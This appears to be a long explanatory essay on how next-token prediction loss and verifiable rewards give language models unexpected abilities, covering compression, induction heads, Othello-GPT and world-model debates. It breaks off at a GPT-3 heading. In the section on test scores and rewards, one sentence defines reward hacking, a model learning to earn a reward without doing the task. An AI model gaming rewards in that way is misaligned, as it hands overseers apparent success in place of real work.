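# How simple training scores give AI models unexpected abilities, and whether they could reward scientific invention

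## The two training signals and what counts as an unexpected ability

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue a piece of text. Developers set up a very large network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes those numbers to improve a score, so nobody programs the model's skills one by one. Developers mainly use two scores. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text, and developers try to lower it. A test score measures how many problems with known answers the model gets right, and developers try to raise it. Neither score directly measures most of what people now use these models for, and some skills appeared before anybody had tried to train for them.

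### Tokens and prediction loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the tokens so far, the model scores every token on the list as a possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "She poured the tea into the", a model might give "cup" a probability of 0.5 and "pot" 0.25, and spread the remaining 0.25 over all the other tokens.

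The prediction loss compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token in that position of the real text. If the sentence about tea went on with "pot", the model pays −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If it went on with "cup", the cost is 0.69. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) A confident correct prediction is cheap, at 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and a probability of 0.01 for the right token costs 4.61. The logarithm also makes the arithmetic convenient. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the summed loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the entire text.

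Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same thing on a different scale. If the two tokens of a text have losses of 1.39 and 0.69, the average loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Some developers report "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss.

A large model can memorise passages of its training text, which would make its loss on those passages lower than its loss on new text. Developers therefore measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training. The choice of text also matters. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used OpenAI's internal code to measure the loss figures he published in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He concedes that this code is a poor test of the company's oldest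 models, given what OpenAI trained them on.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a model's loss per token also depends on how it cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 80 nats on the same passage. One cuts the passage into 100 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8. The other cuts it into 80 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.0, although it predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for both models, removes this distortion.

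### How training lowers the loss

A model's weights are its adjustable numbers, and a current model has billions of them or more. A procedure called gradient descent changes them. The computer takes a batch of text, runs the model on it and calculates the loss. For every weight, it then works out the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch.

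At the model's output, the slope for each token on the list is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if that token came next. In the tea example, when the text continues with "pot", the slope for "pot" is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 and the slope for "cup" is 0.5. The step raises the score of "pot" and lowers the score of "cup", and these changes are larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. The computer then carries these corrections backwards through the network to the weights that produced the scores. No person has to mark the answers, because the text contains the correct token at every position.

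### Shannon's guessing game

Researchers used next-letter prediction to measure language decades before they used it to train models. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient possible encoding would need. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he described asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and revealing the right character after each miss. In one passage the person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%, and the misses clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a longer version, the person kept guessing until they found the right character, and Shannon counted the guesses. With 100 preceding characters known, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From these counts he calculated that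 the entropy of English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter at that length of context. Someone who knew only the 27-character alphabet (26 letters and the space) would need about 4.75 bits per character.

Shannon's paper also explains why prediction and compression are the same problem. If two people always guessed identically, one could send the other only the letters he guessed wrong, and the other could restore the passage by making the same guesses. Better guesses make the message shorter. Pachocki has this equivalence in mind when he calls a pretrained model a compressor.

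Shannon's experiment did not train a model. Prediction became a training target for a competitive neural network much later, a step that ML Frontiers' *The Objective Wars* credits to Yoshua Bengio. His 2003 model predicted the next word from a few preceding ones. Its perplexity was 10 to 20% lower than that of the best n-gram models, which rely on counts of short word sequences. Training took three weeks on 40 processors, and for most commercial purposes the gain did not justify that much computing. OpenAI's GPT models kept the same objective and used far more text and computing power.

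### Test scores and rewards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. An early example from OpenAI was a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, children between nine and twelve scored 60% on the test and OpenAI's model scored 55%. By 2023 the company's best model had little trouble with those problems, and OpenAI moved on to the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, where the model scored 700 out of 800. Once models answer nearly every problem on a benchmark correctly, the score can no longer separate a good model from a better one.

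Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights. Reinforcement learning uses the same sort of check as a training signal. The model produces several attempts at a problem, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If a model writes sixteen solutions to an algebra problem and four end in the right answer, those four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. An update rule then changes the weights so that the token sequences in the four successful solutions become more probable. Researchers call a reward verifiable when an automatic check sets it, such as whether the final number matches the known answer, a computer program passes its tests, or proof-checking software accepts a proof. Careful developers use different problems for training and for the benchmark, for the same reason that they hold out text.

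Prediction loss corrects the model at every token, and each correction pulls it towards text that somebody has already written. A reward comes once per attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, and does not depend on how the model reached its answer. The model can therefore learn methods that appear nowhere in its training text. It can also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

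Developers also use tasks that don't look like exams. For example, they build a practice version of a bank's website and reward a model for completing a transaction there. Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including Google DeepMind and Meta, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is one supplier's description of its own business, so it is weak evidence about how AI companies divide their computing power.

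### Which signal drives which phase

Training usually starts with pretraining, the longest phase, in which gradient descent lowers prediction loss over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions helpfully. Developers then commonly lower prediction loss on a much smaller set of well-written example answers before applying reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead. In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting and further training draw them out. Whether further training can also add abilities is contested.

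Loss is a poor measure of progress in the later phases of training, as Pachocki acknowledges. His main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He writes that this makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity at all. Zvi goes further and thinks loss misses at least half of what matters, since OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and late 2025 while their loss hardly changed.

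### Unexpected in what sense

Researchers often call surprising abilities "emergent" but disagree on what the word means. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the most widely used definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses a thought experiment to show an odd consequence of tying the idea to model size. If people only ever built large models, they would have no failing small ones to compare them with, and so no basis under this definition for calling an ability emergent. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) found at least four uses of the term. Some writers mean an ability that nobody explicitly trained. Others mean anything that a model picked up from its training data, for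 which, Rogers and Luccioni note, "learned" would do just as well.

Here, an unexpected ability is a skill that the training signal did not target, or one that developers did not foresee at that level of loss or score. Targeting a skill means choosing data, a reward or a test in order to produce it. A skill can meet either condition without the other. AI companies have deliberately trained their models on mathematics, yet Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that strong mathematical results would arrive at the particular loss where they did. Developers now expect every new model to learn from examples, although prediction loss still does not single out that skill.

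That ability met both conditions when it first became prominent, in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had been pretrained on general text. A user could type a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", then add a new review, and the model would label it. Its weights did not change; the examples were part of the text it was continuing. Rogers and Luccioni quote a 2021 description of this as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", and it is about as clear a case as the field has. There is still some doubt about what exactly GPT-3 was doing. Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models* describes a test in which researchers attached random labels to the examples and GPT-3's performance barely dropped, so the examples may mostly have conveyed the format and the possible answers. Much larger models do use the pairing of examples with labels,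 and gave reversed answers when researchers reversed the labels.

Translation is a harder case. Models trained without deliberately chosen translation data turned out to translate rather well, which looks like an untargeted skill. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. They found that 1.4% of the training passages mixed English with another language and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. In a collection of 780 billion tokens, that came to more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages. Some pairs carried labels such as "French:", the same format researchers use to ask a model for a translation. Prediction loss had therefore been rewarding translation on a small share of the text.

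To test how much these pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with the pairs and with other bilingual text in their place. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far the wording overlaps with a human translation. Without the pairs, scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt, fell from 12.5 to 5.1 for the model with one billion weights, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 for the model with eight billion. Even when the researchers removed nearly all non-English text, the larger model still scored 17.3, though only languages in Latin script benefited. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the filters let some foreign text through and the larger model was probably under-trained. Still, the accidental translations fairly clearly explain a good deal of the skill in small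 models and less of it in larger ones.

Later work is also mixed. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) confirmed that models translate a word correctly more often when the training text happens to show it in both languages. But *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that further training one of Meta's pretrained Llama models on plain Xhosa text, with no translations, raised its BLEU score from 16.84 to 24.81. Text with translations raised it to 24.88. It seems that once a model has a general grasp of several languages, getting better at one of them brings most of the translation gain.

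So translation is an unexpected ability in a weaker sense than learning from examples. Nobody put the translated pairs in the training data on purpose, but an informed person could have foreseen them. Briakou and colleagues found that the amount of translated text in a language correlates strongly (0.94) with the amount of ordinary text in that language. One definition that Rogers and Luccioni discuss counts an ability as emergent even if training covered it, as long as the developers didn't know that. On that definition, translation would have stopped being emergent once somebody searched the data, which seems strange for a property of a model. It is safer to check the training text before calling an ability untargeted. Outsiders usually cannot do this for the leading commercial models because, according to ML Frontiers, the companies do not publish their pretraining recipes.

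These definitions leave three questions open. The first is why lowering a loss on the next token, or raising a count of right answers, should produce other skills. The second is how far anyone can predict which skills will appear and when. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss falls, but says he does not know what they will be. The third is whether such a score could reward scientific invention. Rewards work best where a check is quick, and Dwarkesh Patel argues in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) that checking a scientific theory can take centuries. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth circles the Sun because the nearer stars would then appear to shift over the year, and they saw no shift. Astronomers first measured that shift in 1838.

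## Why predicting text requires other skills

Web pages, books and program code contain finished examples of many tasks, such as translations, solved sums and answered questions. Language models are usually said to acquire skills because they must be able to do these tasks to predict how the examples end. OpenAI gave this idea a definite form with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described the model as trained "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text", although it could also translate and answer questions a little.

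### The GPT-2 argument

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes tasks in terms of probabilities. Doing a task means producing a suitable output for an input, so a task amounts to a set of probabilities for the possible outputs, given the input and the instruction. A single piece of text can contain the instruction, the input and the output. For example, a translation exercise can be written as the words "translate to french", then an English text, then its French version. A reading exercise can be written as a document, a question and an answer.

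Given a sentence followed by its French translation, the traditional way to train a translator was to lower the prediction loss on the French part only. A language model is trained to lower the same loss on every token, including the French ones. The total loss is a sum over positions, and a flexible enough model can predict one position better without predicting another worse. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence therefore also has the lowest possible loss on the French part, so it translates as well as a purpose-built translator could.

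Radford and colleagues called this a "slightly toy setting". Real training never reaches the lowest possible loss. In their early experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks from such sequences, but much more slowly than models trained directly on the tasks. Ordinary web pages also lack such tidy instructions. The researchers therefore speculated that a model with enough capacity would learn to recognise and carry out the tasks that ordinary text happens to demonstrate, because this improves its predictions. They collected about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and found such demonstrations there. On one page, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. A model that knows some French vocabulary has a lower loss on that sentence.

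### What a guess costs

Suppose a page of exercises contains "37 + 48 =" and the next token is "85". A model that has learned only that a two-digit number follows spreads its probability evenly over 90 numbers, so its loss on this token is ln 90, or 4.50 nats. If it has also learned that the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, nine candidates remain (15, 25 and so on up to 95) and the loss is 2.20. If it can also add the tens but does not carry reliably, only 75 and 85 remain and the loss is 0.69. A model that can add gives "85" a probability of perhaps 0.98, for a loss of 0.02. Each partial rule lowers the loss, so gradient descent can have a slope to follow long before the model has learned to add.

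Translation works the same way, except that some uncertainty always remains. Wei uses the sentence 'The word for "pretty" in Spanish is' as an example of a translation task within next-word prediction. If the next word is "bonita", a model that gives equal probability to 500 Spanish adjectives has a loss of 6.21 nats. A model with a good Spanish vocabulary might still give "bonita" a probability of only 0.5, because the writer could have chosen "bonito" or "linda", so its loss would be 0.69 nats.

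Suppose a detective novel has eight suspects and its last chapter contains the words "The murderer was". A model that guesses evenly among the suspects has a loss of 2.08 nats on the next token, while one that follows the clues well enough to give the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Following the clues therefore reduces the loss by 1.97 nats, but only on a single token. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens the average loss falls by about 0.00002 nats, so the incentive to learn detection is very weak compared with the incentive to learn spelling or grammar. A model that has only learned that novelists like to pick an unlikely suspect might give the culprit a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.92 nats. That is more than half of the possible improvement, without any reasoning about the clues. A fall in loss on such tokens is therefore only weak evidence that a model has the skill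 they seem to require.

No skill helps predict some tokens. Wei's example is a sentence about a network design "initially proposed in 2017, that", where the next word happens to be "relies". Other tokens require more computation than a model can do in one step. Wei gives a multiple-choice question whose answer is the square of 1,331, and a model that must print the letter of the answer immediately cannot work it out first. Guessing evenly among the three options gives a loss of only 1.10 nats.

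LAMBADA, an older test, directly measures how much missing context hurts prediction. It consists of passages whose last word people can predict only if they have read at least 50 tokens of what came before. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on the test from 99.8 to 8.6, or from 4.60 to 2.15 nats. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers could reasonably continue the sentence but not end it, so the model was not using the fact that the word had to be the last one, as any human reader would.

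### Prediction as compression

Shannon saw that two people who guess identically can send each other shortened messages. Arithmetic coding is the modern way to do this with a model's probabilities. Sender and receiver have the same model, and the sender turns the text into one number between 0 and 1. With the probabilities from the example about tea, "cup" gets the range from 0 to 0.5, "pot" gets 0.5 to 0.75, and the other tokens share the rest. If the text continues with "pot", the sender divides that token's range according to the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.5 and takes the first half, from 0.5 to 0.625. The binary digits 100 are enough to identify that range. The receiver uses the model to make the same divisions and recover both tokens.

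The message takes three binary digits, which matches the total loss on its two tokens. Their losses of 1.39 and 0.69 nats add up to 2.08 nats, or exactly 3 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in general, the length of an arithmetic code is within a bit or two of the text's total loss, so lowering prediction loss and shortening the compressed file are the same goal. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the size of the file depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the text.

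Delétang and colleagues then used language models as compressors. Llama 2, a Meta model with seven billion weights, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, against 32.3% for gzip, a standard compression program. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, reduced small greyscale image patches to 43.4%, against 58.5% for PNG, an image format. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it must have found the regularities in each chunk of 2,048 bytes during compression. Small models trained only on Wikipedia could not do this, and one more than doubled the size of the images. Training on varied text seems to have given the larger model a fairly general ability to continue patterns.

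Compression also suggests why training might lead a model to learn rules. There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. A file that lists every answer grows as more sums are added, while the method of addition stays the same length. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) summarises a more general argument of this kind by Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, that training a model to predict the next word well pushes it to learn the hidden laws that generated the data.

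This argument only works if we count the size of the decompression program. Decompressing a file made with Llama 2 also requires the model's weights, and when Delétang and colleagues included them, the "compressed" gigabyte came to about 14 times its original size. Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical ideal, takes program length into account. It averages over all possible prediction programs and gives a program of b bits a starting weight of 2 to the power −b, so short rules begin with an advantage over long lists. Prediction loss doesn't include program length, so a model that stored all 8,100 answers would score as well on them as one that had learned to add.

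### What a low loss guarantees

The GPT-2 argument is about a perfect predictor. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask what follows from the lowest loss that a network of limited size can reach. When a model is trained on documents from some source, its loss is the entropy of the source, which training cannot reduce, plus a gap that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's.

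They then ask whether a test could tell the model's text from the source's by examining k tokens at a time. This test, called a distinguisher, reads the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come from either the model or the source, then returns 1 or 0. It might return 1 if a line of algebra does not follow from the line before. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations and on real ones. If it flags 12% of the model's lines and 5% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.07.

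The theorem describes a training procedure that doesn't require knowing what the tests are. The trainer chooses the largest acceptable advantage ε and a size limit ℓ for the tests, then picks a network size at random from a suitable range. The trainer trains a network of that size and a slightly larger one, each to the lowest loss it can reach. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k per token, the trainer keeps the smaller network, and otherwise continues with larger ones. With a probability of at least 0.9, two networks are enough, and no test within the size limit then has an advantage above ε. The network's size is at most a constant times k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, regardless of document length.

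The proof uses any successful test to build a better predictor. If a test has an advantage of α, the proof multiplies the probability of every k-token continuation the test flags by e to the power −α, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the model's loss by at least α²/4k per token. Cao and Vempala show that a slightly larger network can make this change, so if no slightly larger network can lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. For k = 10 and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts with a loss of at most 10.8 nats per token, which can fall by that amount only about 43,000 times. If the starting size is drawn at random from a list of about 430,000 sizes, then at least nine times out of ten a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by the threshold.

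If a small network can check a kind of derivation, a model trained in this way will write derivations of up to k tokens that are nearly as reliable as those in its training text. That is a real result about where skills could come from, but several of its assumptions do not hold for actual language models:

- It concerns recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running memory. Current language models are transformers, which look back over all the earlier tokens.
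- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size. Gradient descent offers no such guarantee.
- Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text the procedure would need.
- The network may take an enormous number of steps. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound involves raising about 10,000 to a power in the region of 1,000.

Some of that prediction error is probably unavoidable. Anyone can check prime factors by multiplying them, but mathematicians believe that finding the factors of a large enough number is infeasible. A model of realistic speed will therefore fail to complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" once the number is big enough. The guarantee also covers only documents from the same source, so it does not extend to prompts unlike the training text.

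### The memorised table

A network of unlimited size could reach the lowest possible loss on its training text without any skill, by storing a table of which tokens followed each sequence of tokens in the text. Each token's probability is the number of times it followed the sequence divided by the number of times the sequence occurred. If "the cat" occurs 40 times and "sat" follows it 10 times, "sat" gets a probability of 0.25. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studies this table, which gives the exact minimum of the training loss for a model that can represent any function. Sequences of 20 tokens or more rarely occur twice, so the table usually gives a probability of 1 to whatever came next. It has no entry for a sequence that never occurred, so a model that reached the minimum this way could not continue a new document.

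The abilities of language models must therefore come from the ways real networks differ from the table. To measure the difference, Izzo used Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. The models he studied have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. He took roughly 84,000 sequences from the training text, balanced by length and how often they occurred, and compared each model's probabilities with the table's. He measured the distance between them on a scale from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

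The match was almost perfect on 20% of the sample, with a distance of 0.0056 or less. These sequences are mostly repeated markup and boilerplate, such as a full stop followed by a line reading "A:", which occurs more than seven million times. Agreement generally increased with model size and the amount of training.

The worst matches were of two kinds. The first involves sequences that occur only once or twice in the training text. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once, so the table gives a probability of 1 to the word that followed. The largest model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 470 equally likely tokens, which is sensible for an open-ended phrase. Its loss on that training sentence is higher than the table's, but its predictions are far more useful for new text. The second kind looks more like a failure. It involves short sequences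 that have many different continuations but are frequent enough for the counts to be reliable. One fragment of program code occurs 14,151 times, and the largest model's distance from the table was still 0.79.

Two of Izzo's other findings suggest that the departures follow a pattern. Pythia's training cut the text into blocks of 2,049 tokens, and the model predicted each token from the text since the start of its block. A table of sequences that begin at the start of a block would therefore achieve the lowest training loss. The models nevertheless agreed better with the table for sequences that begin anywhere, and shifting the starting point by 1 or 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. They had learned that what follows a phrase does not depend on the phrase's position, although minimising the loss did not require this. Izzo also compared training runs with different random starting weights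 and text order. For the two largest models in that comparison, the runs were closer to each other than to the table. So larger networks trained on the same text tend to generalise in similar ways. These models are small by current standards, and an error in the starting weights of the two largest Pythia models may have affected some of the results.

It is less clear why networks should generalise in useful ways. Pietsch suggests that training resembles the experimental method. A large body of text contains many near-identical passages that differ in one detail. Sometimes the continuation changes with that detail and sometimes it doesn't, so lowering the loss across all the passages separates the details that matter from those that don't. This is a philosophical interpretation, and he offers no measurements to support it. Better evidence comes from researchers who have examined trained networks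 directly.

### Induction heads

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "lamp seven river" and, much later, "lamp" again. A head in an earlier layer has recorded at each position which token came just before, so the position of "seven" holds the information that "lamp" preceded it. At the second "lamp", the induction head searches for a position with that record, finds "seven" and raises the probability that "seven" comes next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that even this simple mechanism needs two layers of attention.

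Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so an induction head lowers the loss. It also works on text that resembles nothing in training. Suppose someone writes 50 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeats the list. No model can average a loss below 10.8 nats per token on the first copy, but a model with an induction head can predict the second copy almost perfectly. The memorised table has no entry for the list, and Izzo gives induction heads as the reason the table cannot account for everything language models do.

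### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Which moves are legal depends on the whole position, which a list of past moves does not show directly. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues described Othello-GPT, a small transformer that they trained to predict the next legal move from such lists, without ever showing it a board.

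The researchers then looked for a board in the network's internal numbers using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read one fact, such as the state of one square, from the numbers at a given layer. According to the summary in *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), the probes recovered which squares were occupied, and when the researchers altered the numbers to flip a square, the network's later moves changed accordingly. The second test matters more because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The summary also describes models trained on ordinary text whose internal numbers place cities and countries in roughly the right geographical arrangement.

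### Features that look useless for the next token

Many squares of an Othello board have no effect on which moves are legal right now. Since the loss at each position depends only on the next move, it is not obvious why a network would keep track of them. Rofin and colleagues call an internal feature useless for the next token if a perfect predictor of that token could do without it. They then separate the gradient, the slope that training follows, into three parts for any chosen position and layer. The parts add up exactly to the whole:

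- The direct part comes from the loss on the very next token.
- The pre-cached part comes from the loss on later tokens, because later positions can look back at this one through attention.
- The shared part bypasses this position's internal state altogether. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful somewhere else also appears here.

The researchers could remove pre-caching by blocking the gradient from later tokens, and sharing by using separate weights for the earlier and later halves of a sequence. They first tried this on artificial tasks in which some feature of the first half of a sequence matters only in the second half. With both removed, the network recorded the feature least reliably. One task requires a circuit like an induction head, and networks without pre-caching could not learn that task.

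In Othello, probes were more accurate on squares that affected the next move than on the others, and the difference grew towards the later layers. The direct part of the gradient had strengthened the network's record of the useful squares but had no detectable effect on its record of the useless ones. The other two parts had strengthened the record of the useless squares, which explains why the network tracks them, and why it tracks them less well.

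Rofin and colleagues repeated the experiment with tiny models trained on simple children's stories. Without pre-caching, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29 nats, and the perplexity from about 13 to about 27. Probes could read most features of grammar, such as whether a word is a noun, about equally well with or without pre-caching. So later tokens shape what a network computes, which weakens the complaint that next-token training must be short-sighted but does not show that models plan. In Gemma 2, a Google language model, the features that mattered most for later tokens relative to the next one were, if anything, less useful than others for predicting up to five tokens ahead.

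### Local rules or a coherent model

Some researchers doubt that such networks contain anything as orderly as a board or a map. They think the networks hold many local rules of thumb that usually give the right next token but fail in situations the rules don't cover. The best-known evidence comes from Vafa and colleagues, who in 2024 trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. Their most accurate model made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues have since raised similar doubts about Othello-GPT and about a model trained on planetary orbits.

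*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for another transformer trained on taxi rides. Its most probable next turn was legal 100% of the time on ordinary rides, but it scored 85% on a test of how well it coped with forced detours. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has learned the whole map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reply that Vafa and colleagues judged the map by the model's behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues instead looked inside the most accurate taxi model. From its internal numbers, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. To test whether the model also represented the streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed the model a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The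 correct neighbour's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The model also contained a pattern for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

They trace the model's errors to crowding. It stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns, most of whose variation fits into 244 dimensions. Rides in the reconstruction test had a median distance of 32 moves to the destination, compared with 9 in training. On such rides, the signal for the current position could weaken until the pattern for a wrong intersection dominated and the model made an illegal turn. This happened on 8.5% of rides. Removing the interfering patterns, or strengthening the correct one, eliminated much of the probability the model gave to illegal turns.

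This is a convincing answer for that model, though a closed world of 4,516 intersections is very different from ordinary text. One finding also fits the sceptical reading fairly well. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so the network's internal map is partly organised around what the loss trained it to predict, which was the next possible turn.

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested more directly whether learning single steps teaches a general rule. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that obey a rule, for instance that "left" always undoes "right". They trained networks on 95% of the possible steps and tested them on the remaining 5%, which anyone who had the rule could work out. Networks that saw every intermediate state during training learned the steps they were shown but did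 no better than chance on the unseen ones, so they had in effect memorised a table of steps. This was true of transformers, recurrent networks and a third design. Much of the time, the networks behaved as if two different actions were the same.

The researchers then trained networks on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden, so a network had to combine two actions internally instead of looking up the next state from the intermediate one. Average accuracy on the unseen steps rose to 96% for three kinds of rule, but every network failed on a rule about actions that repeat in a cycle.

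A similar difference appeared when the researchers gave pretrained language models further training on facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, with the names changed. After training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models correctly completed unseen relations that followed from the facts about 1% of the time. After training on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leaves out Ines, they named unseen grandparents correctly 73% of the time. Neither wording taught them to turn "Dana's parent is Ines" around into "Ines's child is Dana", perhaps because a parent can have several children. Results also depended on how many inferences a fact required. In one artificial world, a transformer trained on hidden two-step paths got 95% of the unseen steps right when they followed directly from what it had seen, but only 49% when they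 needed one more inference. Training on paths of four hidden steps raised the second figure to 95%. In these experiments, how far a network generalised depended heavily on how much of the working the training data left out.

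## What appeared as prediction loss fell, 2017 to 2026

OpenAI's models provide the longest public record of which abilities appeared as loss on ordinary text fell. The record starts in 2017 and, since November 2026, has included loss figures for the company's recent models. AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

### A sentiment detector in a review model

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI, described a recurrent network trained to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. Its running memory held 4,096 numbers, called units. After a month of training on 82 million reviews, its loss was about 1.12 bits (0.78 nats) per character.

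The training signal contained no information about whether a review was favourable. After training, the researchers ran film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative through the network, and fitted a simple formula to predict the labels from the values of the network's units. On a standard collection, the formula got 91.8% of the labels right, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system. It relied mostly on a single unit. On a larger set of film reviews, checking only whether that unit was above a threshold gave 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units gave 92.9%. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, it wrote favourable or hostile reviews, respectively.

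A unit that tracks sentiment lowers the loss because knowing the reviewer's opinion helps the network predict many later characters. A customer who begins by complaining that the strap broke is more likely to go on to write "waste of money" than "would buy again". OpenAI said it was surprised to find such a readable feature. It may be less surprising that the network learned sentiment at all, since its training text consisted entirely of product reviews. The network also did worse on text that was less like a review.

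### GPT-2 and tasks without training examples

GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, and in 2019 Radford and colleagues tried it on standard tests without using any of the tests' training examples. They only arranged the input so that the answer was a natural continuation. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article, because web users often write it before a short version. The summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. Without "TL;DR:", the score fell by 6.4 points, so the prompt did make the model attempt a summary.

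Most of the other results were also modest. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on questions about a passage, against about 89 for people. Its translations from English into French got a BLEU score of 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its closest French equivalent. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5. Even 11.5 surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text. They found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text.

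GPT-2 also correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, while its smallest version answered less than 1%. On the 1% of questions where GPT-2 was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time, so its probabilities gave some indication of which answers were correct. These scores were too low to make GPT-2 useful as a translator or a reference book. They counted as evidence because one training signal had produced some ability at several unrelated tasks, and larger versions generally did better.

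### GPT-3 and arithmetic

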